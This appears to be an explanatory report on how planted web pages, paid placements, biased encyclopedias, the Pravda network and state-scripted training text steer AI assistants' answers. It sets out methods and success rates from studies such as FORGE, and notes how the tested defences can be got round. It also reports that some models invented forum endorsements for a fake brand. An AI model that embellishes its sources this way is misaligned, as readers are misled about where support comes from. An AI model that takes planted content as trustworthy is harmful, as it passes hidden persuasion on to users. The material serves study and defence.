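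Employees of one provider told the newspaper that they pay for placement on news sites because models give established media more weight, and use cheaper self-publishing accounts for material that news sites reject. The provider asks the assistant the same questions before and after, and counts the job as done when the brand appears. This test is weak because answers vary from one run to the next. Wang Sheng of People's Daily Online told the newspaper that a model may collect a low-quality promotional article without relying on it.

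### Tests by journalists

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes Germain's account that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking less than 24 hours later. The assistants almost certainly found the page by searching the web, not through training as Schneier's title implies, because a day is far too short for a company to retrain and release a model.

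In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that his site doesn't get much traffic. Futurism adds that Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled. The other chatbots sometimes said the article might be a joke, but seemed to stop after Germain added a line saying that it wasn't satire. Their answers had expressed doubt about whether he was serious, and his own assurance was apparently enough to remove it.

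A planted hot-dog ranking of journalists has no other pages to compete with. An assistant that searches for such a ranking and finds only that page can repeat it, say that it found nothing reliable, or warn that it has only one source. A search about water jugs returns pages from manufacturers, shops and consumer groups, and a planted page has to displace some of them.

The commercial examples are closer to that situation but less well documented. Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant, told the BBC that a company can put its own brand first in a "best of" list on its website and expect Google and ChatGPT to cite it. His example was Google's AI results for hair-transplant clinics in Turkey. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

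### A made-up concept, and some made-up products

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a much more systematic test on ten assistants, four from the English-language web and six Chinese. They wrote about an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on a subject that people already discuss. They published one article per topic on each of nine public platforms that the assistants often cite, for a total of 27. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures so that the researchers could recognize the material in an answer even without a link.

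Within seven days, eight of the ten assistants had cited an article about the made-up concept. Only three had cited the opinion pieces, and three an article about the product. Over the week, 176 of 1,004 answers (17.5%) cited a planted article, with the concept accounting for 129 of these. Seventy-five answers (7.5%) contained one of the distinctive details.

The product result bears most directly on recommendations because the questions were about what to buy. Counting only answers from the day an assistant first cited a product article, 31 of 85 cited one, but only 4 contained any of its distinctive details. An assistant can evidently link to a planted page and take little from it, which makes this result less alarming than the Apollo-9 result. However, an answer could have named the product without repeating any of the planted details.

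The researchers also planted three posts about each of ten more invented topics, including products, places and foods. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or distinctive detail within a week, and seven led at least five of the ten assistants to cite a post. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% contained one of its details. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, summed up the study for the search trade by saying that other topics mostly "didn't land", which is fair for the opinion and the product but not for most of these ten.

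It isn't clear why the first invented product did so much worse than most of these. Liu and colleagues suggest that existing coverage dilutes a planted article, but they don't claim to have isolated a cause, and the topics differed in other ways too.

The choice of website made a large difference. In each of five matched pairs of articles on obscure places, the researchers put one article on a platform that assistants often cite and the other on a platform they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited platform appeared first in every pair. On the other platforms, it took at least 20 posts for any to appear, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations in a week. All the articles followed the same template, so the experiment did not test the effect of style.

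Publishing more articles on one platform also brought more citations, with diminishing returns. Six invented topics, each with a different number of articles from 1 to 20, received between 24 and 128 citations each, so 20 times as many articles went with about five times as many citations. The comparison is rough because the topic changed along with the number of articles. The researchers deleted all 27 original articles after eleven days, but the Chinese assistant Doubao was still citing some of them four days later.

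Liu and colleagues paid a commercial provider $14 to promote an invented scientific imaging technique, which again had no competitors. The provider published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented details. This single purchase links a payment to an answer more directly than the television report does, but it gives no success rate.

### One page where there are no others

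A data void is a subject on which a search finds little or nothing. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created 56 of them and filled each with a single page. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject in three tones (neutral, excited and sceptical), which gave 504 answers.

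The planted page or its content turned up in 31% of the answers. The most important factor was the site that hosted the page:

| Where the page was | Answers in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| A site more than six years old | 101 of 180 (56%) |
| A new site that the researchers had submitted to Google | 55 of 189 (29%) |
| A new site left for search engines to find | 0 of 135 |

If Germain's website was well established, this may explain why his page worked within a day while 40 posts on a self-hosted blog didn't. It also fits the formula in which a page must be retrieved before its text can matter.

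Guerra and colleagues also tested page features that many guides recommend, including an early summary, statistics, citations and correct technical terms. These features, which together make a page look more like a reference article, had no detectable effect. Only ten of the 56 pages lacked them, so the researchers could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds but not a smaller effect.

To choose the features, they had first examined which existing web pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited for 282 difficult search questions. Pages with an authoritative, instructional tone had 25% lower odds of citation than others. Pages with promotional wording and few facts had 65% lower odds, but the margin of error ran from 98% lower to nearly six times higher. These are only correlations, and they add little to what the earlier experiments showed about whether sales talk hurts a page's chances.

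Of the 149 answers that cited or used planted content, 26.8% included a warning or expressed doubt. The share was 16% for neutral questions and 41% for sceptical ones, but asking sceptically didn't reliably keep the planted page out of the answer.

All these questions mentioned the invented claim or term. Someone who asks "is this supplement safe for my child?" has already heard the name, and the planted page then confirms it. The experiment doesn't show that the page would reach a parent who asked which supplements are safe.

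### FORGE: real pages with an invented brand

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested the harder case of an invented brand competing with real ones. Their benchmark, FORGE (Fake Online Recommendations in Generative Environments), covers 225 products and services in 15 categories, from phones and skin cream to restaurants in Shenzhen. A typical question is which five screen protectors are most worth buying.

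For each question, Luo and Chen ran a live web search and saved the first ten usable pages. On each of the top three, they replaced the main brand with an invented one, such as "Lange" for a phone. They kept the page's address, position, length and style the same and added no hidden instructions. Twelve models then read the ten pages and answered the question. Luo and Chen counted a model as fooled whenever its answer named the invented brand.

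That happened in 1,154 of 2,700 answers, or 42.7%. Of those 1,154 answers, 99% put the brand in the list of recommendations and 57% put it first. The invented names almost never came up by accident. They appeared in none of the 275 answers based on the original pages.

| Model | Brand swapped on top three pages | Same, with a warning to the model | Top three pages replaced by invented reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
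| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 51% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 28% | 30% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31% | 31% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37% | 30% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 84% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46% | 38% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 80% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 53% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 53% | 85% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73% | 72% | 100% |
| Ministral 3 (reasoning) | 74% | 73% | 99% |

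The first two columns cover all 225 products, and the last covers 75 of them.

FORGE changed only the brand in the text, so it measures how far models trust the pages they retrieve. It can't show an effect of neutral tone because it didn't vary the tone. It also starts from pages that are already at the top of the search results, a position a real operator would have to work or pay for.

#### How many pages, and where

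The paper's title refers to a smaller test of the six open-weight models on 45 digital products. Changing only the first page fooled these models in 2% to 27% of cases, changing three pages in 16% to 64%, and changing all ten in 44% to 100%. These results aren't directly comparable with the 13.3% to 73.8% range for three pages, which covers all twelve models and every category.

A single altered page had much less effect when it ranked below first place. Averaged over the six models, it fooled them 1% to 4% of the time. Suppose an operator's page ranks first in one search out of ten and lower in the rest. If a first-ranked page fools a model 27% of the time and a lower one 2%, the brand gets into 0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 4.5% of answers, and most of those come from the searches where the page ranks first.

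Both results agree with the experiments on paired texts, where the first text almost always won and repetition outweighed a better source.

#### Which products

Restaurants were the easiest category to fake, with a fooled rate of 81.7%, followed by local services (60.6%) and food supplements (60.0%). Phones and computers were the hardest, at 22.8%. Luo and Chen attribute the differences to the models' prior knowledge of each market. They asked six models for brands without giving them any pages, then measured the overlap between each pair of answers as the number of brands both models named divided by the number either named. If two models name five brands each and share three, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Categories with more overlap tended to have lower fooled rates, with a correlation of −0.65.

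The explanation makes sense, but it rests on 15 categories that also differ in other ways. For example, real search results for restaurants name many different places, so no real competitor stands out.

An English version with 30 products kept the same order of categories, with smartphones at 43%, skincare at 58% and restaurants in San Francisco at 87%. The order of the models changed a good deal, so the Chinese table isn't a sound basis for choosing an assistant. Gemini 3 Flash, the most resistant model in Chinese, recommended the invented brand in 60% of the English trials, compared with 22% in the matching Chinese categories.

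#### Whether reasoning helps

Luo and Chen tested two models with and without reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B named the invented brand in 56.9% of answers with reasoning and 38.7% without it. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the figures were 80.4% and 71.6%. Luo and Chen conclude that a model's reasoning about altered pages tends to lead it to recommend the brand.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because Qwen also used reasoning in the main test, and its rate there was only 45.8%. Part of the difference may therefore come from variation between runs, although both models moved in the same direction.

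Better answers came with much longer reasoning. The median length was about 8,000 characters when a model mentioned the invented brand and rejected it, compared with about 1,400 when it recommended the brand. Catching the fake may require a thorough check, or a model that has flagged the brand for some other reason may write more about it.

#### Invented community support

Some models made up evidence of popularity that wasn't in the altered pages. Asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 described the invented brand Langyu as "frequently recommended" in technical communities like V2EX, a Chinese forum. DeepSeek V4 Pro said that review sites and user forums often named it as a first choice. Depending on the model, answers that named an invented brand contained 1.5 to 11 times as many phrases like these as answers that didn't.

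This matters for covert persuasion because the operator doesn't have to fake all the support. A reader who sees that a forum recommends the brand can't tell that the model added the forum. Still, models may embellish real brands just as freely. In the same answer, Claude praised a real competitor's sales and reputation across several platforms.

#### Invented reviews in place of real pages

Luo and Chen also tried two other alterations on 75 of the products. When they added a short promotional paragraph to each of the top three pages and left the real brands in place, the average fooled rate was 25%, compared with 38% for swapping the brand on the same products. When they replaced the three pages with complete machine-written reviews that praised the invented brand, the rate was 78%.

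If models strongly discounted sales talk, the invented reviews should have done badly. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the brand less often after reading them than after the swap (24% compared with 47% on these products), possibly because it discounts synthetic articles. But the reviews left out every real brand and kept to one subject, which could easily outweigh a penalty for tone. We would learn much more about the effect of style from a version of this test with promotional and flat reviews of equal length, which would be inexpensive to run.

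### Four defences

Luo and Chen tested four ways to protect the models, and none was good enough to use as it stands.

The simplest was a warning that told the model to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands without support from several independent sources, and to rank them lower or leave them out. The average fooled rate rose from 43% to 53%. The six open models barely changed, while the six closed ones got worse by 24 percentage points on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 40% to 84%. Luo and Chen think the warning draws the model's attention to a brand it would otherwise have passed over. The invented brand also appeared on three separate websites, so a model that took the instruction literally could have counted them as independent support.

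The next defence kept only brands that the same model also recommended when it had no pages to read. It removed about 95% of the invented brands, but also 68% of the real ones. This filter makes the web search almost pointless, because the search can't add any brand that the model wouldn't have recommended without it. The filter would block a new, honest jug maker along with the fake ones.

The agreement filter kept only brands that appeared on at least four of the ten pages. It removed 90% of the invented brands, but also 63% of the real ones. The threshold of four worked because the researchers had altered exactly three pages. With a threshold of three, the filter removed only 2% of the invented brands, so an operator who could place a fourth page would probably get past the threshold of four too.

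The last defence reordered the pages before the model read them, putting editorial sites first, then shops and other commercial sites, then platforms where anyone can post. Across the six open models, this lowered the fooled rate from 50.4% to 42.1% without discarding any real brands. The net improvement was small because 219 answers stopped naming the invented brand but 106 others started naming it.

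FORGE may underestimate how well reordering works as a defence, because it altered the top three pages regardless of the type of site, and reordering sometimes moved an altered editorial page up to first place. Many operators can't publish on news sites. But the provider in Beijing was already paying for placement on them, and reordering would move such a customer's pages up at no extra cost.

### How often do assistants cite promotional pages?

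Citation audits can show how much commercial material assistants use in ordinary answers, which the cases and FORGE cannot. The audits' percentages are easy to misread because they measure different things.

Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, reports on an audit of 106,758 citations. The 86% is the share of answers that cite at least one commercial source, and it is high partly because an answer usually cites several pages. If an answer has ten citations, each with an independent 18% chance of being commercial, the chance that at least one is commercial is 1 − 0.82^10, or about 86%.

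The same audit found that 25.4% of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or paid ties. An affiliate site earns a commission when a reader follows its link and buys something. TechRadar and Forbes Advisor, which publish product reviews, were the leading sites of this kind. The audit's author sells article placements, as Rijo points out, and so has an interest in showing that such articles get cited.

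Companies also publish their own rankings. Il Post's *Influenzare le risposte dei chatbot può essere semplice* (2026) reports counts by The Atlantic. The shopping platform Shopify had published at least 60 "best of" lists that put Shopify first, the design company Figma had published at least six with itself at the top, and ClickUp, which makes project-management software, had published almost 300 lists. These counts show the companies' effort but don't measure whether the lists changed what assistants recommend.

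Il Post also cites an analysis by Ahrefs, a search-optimization company, in which lists of the best products made up 44% of the pages that AI systems cited. Il Post doesn't give the number of pages or the questions covered, and the 44% presumably includes lists by consumer groups as well as by sellers. Anyone who opens a list on a seller's own website can see whose it is, but someone reading an assistant's answer may never open the page.

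Sellers also post in places where readers expect to hear from ordinary users. The moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements and longevity banned posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because they believed that companies selling these products were writing the posts to influence chatbots. Il Post reports that Reddit is the second most cited site in ChatGPT's answers, after Wikipedia.

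Two of the studies above measured how open assistants' sources are to planted pages. Liu and colleagues put the same 120 questions to each of ten assistants in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. Of the ten sites each assistant cited most, an average of 8.2 let ordinary users publish. Grok supplied more than a third of all the citations, so the totals reflect Grok more than any other assistant. In FORGE's 225 searches, the first result, which affects the recommendation most, was also the most likely to be on a site where anyone can post. It was on such a site at least 52% of the time, compared with 25% for the second result.

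These figures show only how much opportunity advertisers have to plant pages, because most posts on open platforms aren't advertising. Liu and colleagues warn against labelling a single page as paid promotion without outside evidence, since the same page might come from ordinary marketing. For the same reason, an audit that relies on disclosures can count affiliate pages and labelled advertorials but misses undisclosed ones. The Velmar entry would be among the 74.6% of pages that disclosed no commercial ties.

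## Have political actors reached assistants through encyclopedias and news-style sites?

Political material has reached assistants through both encyclopedias and news-style sites. Journalists have found ChatGPT citing Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI writes with a language model, and auditors have found chatbots citing a Kremlin-linked network of news-style sites. Researchers have also found that the kind of data used to train models contains text scripted by the Chinese state. None of this work shows that a neutral tone led models to use the material. The volume of text, a shortage of competing pages or the host site's reputation is usually enough to explain the result. Tone matters most clearly on Wikipedia, where human editors remove text that sounds like promotion.

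### What Wikipedia means by neutral

Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view in every article, and editors can't waive the rule by consensus. Articles must give each significant view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, attribute opinions to the people who hold them, and state undisputed facts plainly. A fringe view should get little room or none, so giving both sides equal space can break the rule. Wikipedia also warns that the choice and order of facts can slant an article that contains no opinions.

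The Velmar entry would fail this policy because it leaves out the consumer group that ranked the jug sixth. But an editor who had never heard of the ranking wouldn't notice the omission. The policy's rules on wording are much easier to enforce than its rules on balance, because anyone can spot a superlative.

The policy can even help a slanted passage survive. It tells editors not to delete sourced material just because it seems biased, and to try rewriting it in a more neutral tone first. Editors are also supposed to balance it with other sources, but that takes research. An editor who only fixes the tone of a promotional paragraph leaves the claim in place and removes the wording that could have alerted readers to the bias.

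In June 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, introduced a separate rule requiring paid editors to disclose their "employer, client, and affiliation", according to The Register's *Wikipedia insists paid editors reveal their bits in public* (2014). Editors can do so on their user page or the article's talk page, so an assistant that retrieves only the article wouldn't see the disclosure. The Signpost (2014), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's volunteers, expected selective enforcement because the rule is broad enough to catch well-meaning editors.

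### Paid edits that nobody disclosed

The disclosure rule followed a scandal over Wiki-PR, a firm founded in Austin, Texas, in 2010. The Signpost's *Wiki-PR's extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (2013) reported that the firm had created, edited or maintained several thousand articles for paying clients through concealed accounts. In marketing copy on its website, Wiki-PR claimed more than 12,000 clients.

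Wiki-PR's references helped expose it. Wikipedia articles need sources, so the firm planted articles on websites that anyone can contribute to and then cited them. It kept using the same websites, which connected otherwise unrelated Wikipedia articles. Several customers also told journalists that they had hired the firm. The investigation began in 2012, and by late October 2013 Wikipedia had blocked more than 250 accounts and banned the company, so the earliest edits could have stood for about three years. After the ban, according to former employees, another firm with the same founders continued to edit clients' articles.

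In 2015, a year after the disclosure rule took effect, volunteers uncovered a larger ring of 381 accounts. Its members had extorted money from businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected.

The 2026 reporting covers Wikipedia edits made for governments as well as companies. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, six former employees of Portland Communications describe work on Wikipedia for clients including Qatar, which faced criticism over the deaths of migrant workers before the 2022 football World Cup. Wikipedia editors had caught Portland before, so the firm hired a middleman this time, according to the Bureau. Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to the Bureau's questions.

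The Bureau found that some edits changed the caveats around negative press coverage or buried it under more favourable material, while others obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. As described, these edits worked through emphasis and order, much like the Velmar entry. In another case, according to U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, consultants deleted criticism and independent evaluations from the article on AGRA, a farming initiative in Africa. Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry* reports that edits also promoted one side in the dispute over Libya's government after Gaddafi.

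One person ran the 26 accounts behind this work, and Wikipedia eventually banned them on suspicion of paid editing. It reversed the AGRA edits after the violations were discovered. It is unclear how long a typical edit survived, but some could have lasted for years, since the Jerusalem Post dates Portland's contract with Qatar to 2013 and the Bureau published in January 2026.

Alberto Fittarelli, who researches influence operations, told the Bureau that small changes are likely to last longer than large ones. Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) quotes him saying that such edits seem credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable". This is an experienced investigator's judgement, and it would be hard to test because any sample would leave out the edits that nobody has noticed.

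There seems to be no study of whether any of these edits changed an assistant's answer. They could have, since Wikipedia is the most cited site in ChatGPT's answers, according to a count reported by Il Post. A neutral tone keeps the text on the page long enough for an assistant to find it. After that, the site's reputation and the close match between an encyclopedia article and a factual question could explain any influence the text has, even if assistants place no extra trust in a neutral tone.

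### Grokipedia as a source

Grokipedia is relevant here because it is written as a reference work, assistants cite it, and researchers have measured its slant. It isn't a clear case of covert persuasion, because xAI openly owns it and nobody has shown that the company intends it to persuade.

Grokipedia opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and now has more than 6 million, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026) in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. They cite an analysis by the search company Ahrefs, which had found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers by March 2026, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, 70 times as many.

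The Guardian asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and it cited Grokipedia nine times. In *LLM Brainrot Is Here*, Gizmodo reports getting similar citations from similar questions. Journalists chose the questions, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would see Grokipedia cited.

80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia As Source* reports the Guardian's finding that ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when asked to repeat well-known falsehoods about the HIV epidemic or the attack on the US Capitol. It did cite the site on more obscure matters, such as the Iranian telephone company MTN-Irancell, and repeated stronger claims about the company's government links than Wikipedia makes. This again looks like an effect of scarce sources, because far fewer pages discuss MTN-Irancell's ownership than discuss HIV. OpenAI may also have trained the model to be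 careful about famous falsehoods, which would produce the same pattern.

For a while, outsiders could also influence Grokipedia's articles. Readers suggested changes and a model decided whether to accept them, at first taking a median of about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson examined factual suggestions from before the end of April 2026 and found that the system had approved or implemented 76.5% of them. Most suggestions were presumably honest, but the logs also contain attempts to slant entries politically. The decisions later stopped, and when DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, they found no change in the text of any. An assistant that cites Grokipedia may now repeat a mistake that readers reported months ago.

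#### How slanted are its articles?

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. For every sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. The difference, averaged over the article, is its lean:

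lean = average of [P(author supports conservatives) − P(author supports liberals)]

lean shift = lean on Grokipedia − lean on Wikipedia

In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies had a shift to the right, by 0.126 on average. Democrats' biographies had an average shift of 0.001, with 53% moving right. That looks like plain favouritism towards one party, but Koch and Posztos found that a politician's own ideology explains the pattern better. They placed 1,022 politicians on a left–right scale based on votes in Congress, where negative scores are liberal and positive ones conservative, and fitted a line to the November articles:

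lean shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

A conservative with a score of 0.5 shifts about 0.18 to the right, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 shifts about 0.05 to the left. The line crosses zero at about −0.3, so moderate Democrats move right, more liberal ones move left, and their shifts roughly cancel out. Koch and Posztos describe this as stretching the spectrum, but the stretch is lopsided, since the conservative in this example moves about four times as far as the liberal.

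They also checked whether Musk's political spending made a difference. The 27 Republicans in races where his political committee spent at least $100,000 had an average shift of 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. The gap could easily be due to chance, but the test is too small to rule out a modest increase from the spending.

The classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. Both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed an abortion ban in 2019, but Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". With that phrase, the estimated probability that the author supports conservatives rises from almost 0 to almost 1, though a reader might consider it a fair description of DeWine. Averages over many sentences are less erratic, but some of the measured slant may come from Grokipedia including more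 about what politicians believe.

Other comparisons have found mixed results on how Grokipedia treats politicians. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that its articles on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament cite fewer high-quality sources than Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also gave alleged controversies more prominence in its articles on Keir Starmer and Pramila Jayapal, two that differed greatly from Wikipedia's. But *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes earlier research that found more praise and less emphasis on conflict in Grokipedia's articles on US politics. Two articles chosen for being unusual can't outweigh that systematic comparison. The praise also fits Koch and Posztos's suggestion that the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

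Grokipedia shows that text in the format of an encyclopedia can have a measurable slant. It is unknown whether assistants that cite it repeat the slant in their answers, or whether they would cite the same material less if it read like an opinion column.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material as news. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the network writes nothing original and copies from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

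Hardly anyone seems to read these sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the sites were aimed at chatbots and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The idea is that assistants will absorb a claim if enough copies of it are online.

A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy also mentions 207 false claims, but this audit covered only 15.

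Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives, from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. They concluded that such references mainly reflect gaps in the information available on a subject, and that successful manipulation of the models isn't needed to explain them.

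| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Subjects | 15 false stories from the network | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked narratives |
| Answers repeating falsehoods | 33% | 5% |

### Why the audits disagree

The choice of questions could explain much of the gap. NewsGuard asked only about stories that the Pravda network was known to have spread. An audit that also asks about better-covered topics will get a lower rate even if the chatbots behave identically. Suppose chatbots repeat a falsehood in a third of answers about the network's stories and never on anything else. If 15% of the questions are about those stories, the overall rate is 0.15 × 0.33, or 5%.

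But the questions can't be the whole explanation, because Alyukov and colleagues reused some of NewsGuard's questions. One asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to their study, lists no Pravda references for that prompt. In an informal test published in November by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot called this story and another that NewsGuard had tested false, and linked to fact-checkers.

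Timing is a likely reason. When a false story first appears, little has been published to contradict it. Later, fact-checkers write about it, an audit makes the news, and a search returns the corrections. Something similar seems to have happened with the Apollo-9 wristband, which assistants now identify as a fake. Auditors who reuse a published question may therefore be asking about a story that the first audit helped to correct. Developers could also have blocked the sites after the bad publicity, and the figures can't separate these two explanations.

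The choice of chatbots also affects the results. NewsGuard's ten included smaller services such as Inflection's Pi and You.com's assistant, and a few weak performers can raise the average. Both audits also covered very few subjects. With 13 prompts, one unrepresentative subject can move the result by several points. Alyukov and colleagues present their study as preliminary.

Grooming and missing sources are partly compatible explanations, because grooming describes what the operator intends and a gap in the sources describes why it works. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots and Russian state media, cites research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target subjects on which a search finds few legitimate sources. Lawfare distinguishes such deliberate attempts from accidents, in which a false story has spread so widely across obscure outlets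 that it turns up in ordinary searches, though an assistant would retrieve the page in either case.

The disagreement has practical consequences. If volume alone were enough, Pravda articles should turn up even on subjects that reputable news organizations cover well. If scarcity of good coverage matters more, they should turn up mostly on neglected subjects, and publishing good articles on those subjects would help more than hunting for propaganda sites. The evidence so far favours scarcity and agrees with the experiments on invented subjects, where a single planted page turned up in almost a third of answers.

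Neither audit tested the effect of tone. The network copies from many sources, so its articles presumably range from dry agency reports to angry commentary, but nobody has compared how often each kind gets cited. Looking like a news site probably helps little, because text extraction discards the layout.

### State media in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a slower route, through the text models learn from. Its main case is China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, including commercial ones, which print them as news. This fits the definition of covert persuasion better than the Pravda sites do, because readers of a commercial paper can't see that the state wrote the article.

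#### How they measured exposure

The researchers combined 530,694 scripted newspaper articles from earlier work with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They then searched for matching text in the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset of web pages.

They counted two documents as a match when their sequences of five consecutive words overlapped enough. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure is:

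similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

If two documents have 500 sequences each and share 100 of them, they score 100/500 = 0.2, which was the threshold. Copying a 104-word passage would be enough, since the passage contains 100 sequences.

By this measure, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated text, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned specific political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread to other parts of the web, where its origin is much harder to see.

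Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

#### What it does to answers

To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, extra training on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages containing neither. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered political questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time.

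All three sets made the model more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted news had the strongest effect. In one example, the original model and the one trained on random pages called China an autocracy, while the one trained on scripted news called it a democratic country.

Commercial models' answers are consistent with the same thing having happened to them. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 identical questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and removed the labels. Nine research assistants judged which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government, and picked the one from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, their choices were about even.

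Larger models' answers differed more between the two languages. A language model judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. For the Claude models of that time, it did so in 68.8% for Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Opus. Questions from real users gave similar results. These models are old now, but the researchers repeated the comparison with the newest models at publication and found the same pattern. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a companion website by Waight, Yang and colleagues, lets readers explore that comparison.

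Finally, they looked at 37 countries, each with at least 70% of its language's speakers. Where the press is less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English.

The country comparison is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Chinese and English answers may also differ because Chinese writers are kinder to China than English-language writers are, even without an official script, or because assistant training works differently in each language. Waight and colleagues concede that no single study settles the matter and rest their case on all six together. The Llama experiment is the strongest part because the researchers changed the training text and saw the answers change, though nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training.

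Of these political cases, the comparison between scripted and other state news comes closest to testing style. It doesn't test neutral style, though, because the scripted articles probably differ in their claims as well as their wording. The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and publishes in a language with few other speakers and little training data. Bombastic text could have all of these features.

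The state also makes rival accounts scarce by censoring them, while the scripts add copies of the official one. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes the same problem in Russian-language text. Since Russia tightened its restrictions on what it calls LGBT propaganda in 2023, web pages in Russian on the subject have disproportionately given the state's view, because the law suppresses other views.

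### How training differs from retrieval

Text in an assistant's training data can influence any answer it gives, including the many it gives without searching, whereas a web page influences only the answers for which the assistant retrieves it.

| | Retrieval | Training |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | within hours or days of publication | when a developer trains a new model |
| How much text it takes | one page, if there are no rivals | thousands of articles in the Llama experiment |
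| What the reader sees | often a citation | no source at all |
| How to undo it | delete or block the page | filter the data and train again |

Influence through training data is harder to trace than influence through cited web pages, because the reader has no citation to follow. A reader who follows a link to a Pravda site can look up who runs it. If a model learned the same claim from 50 copies of a scripted article, the reader can't find the source, even by asking the model.

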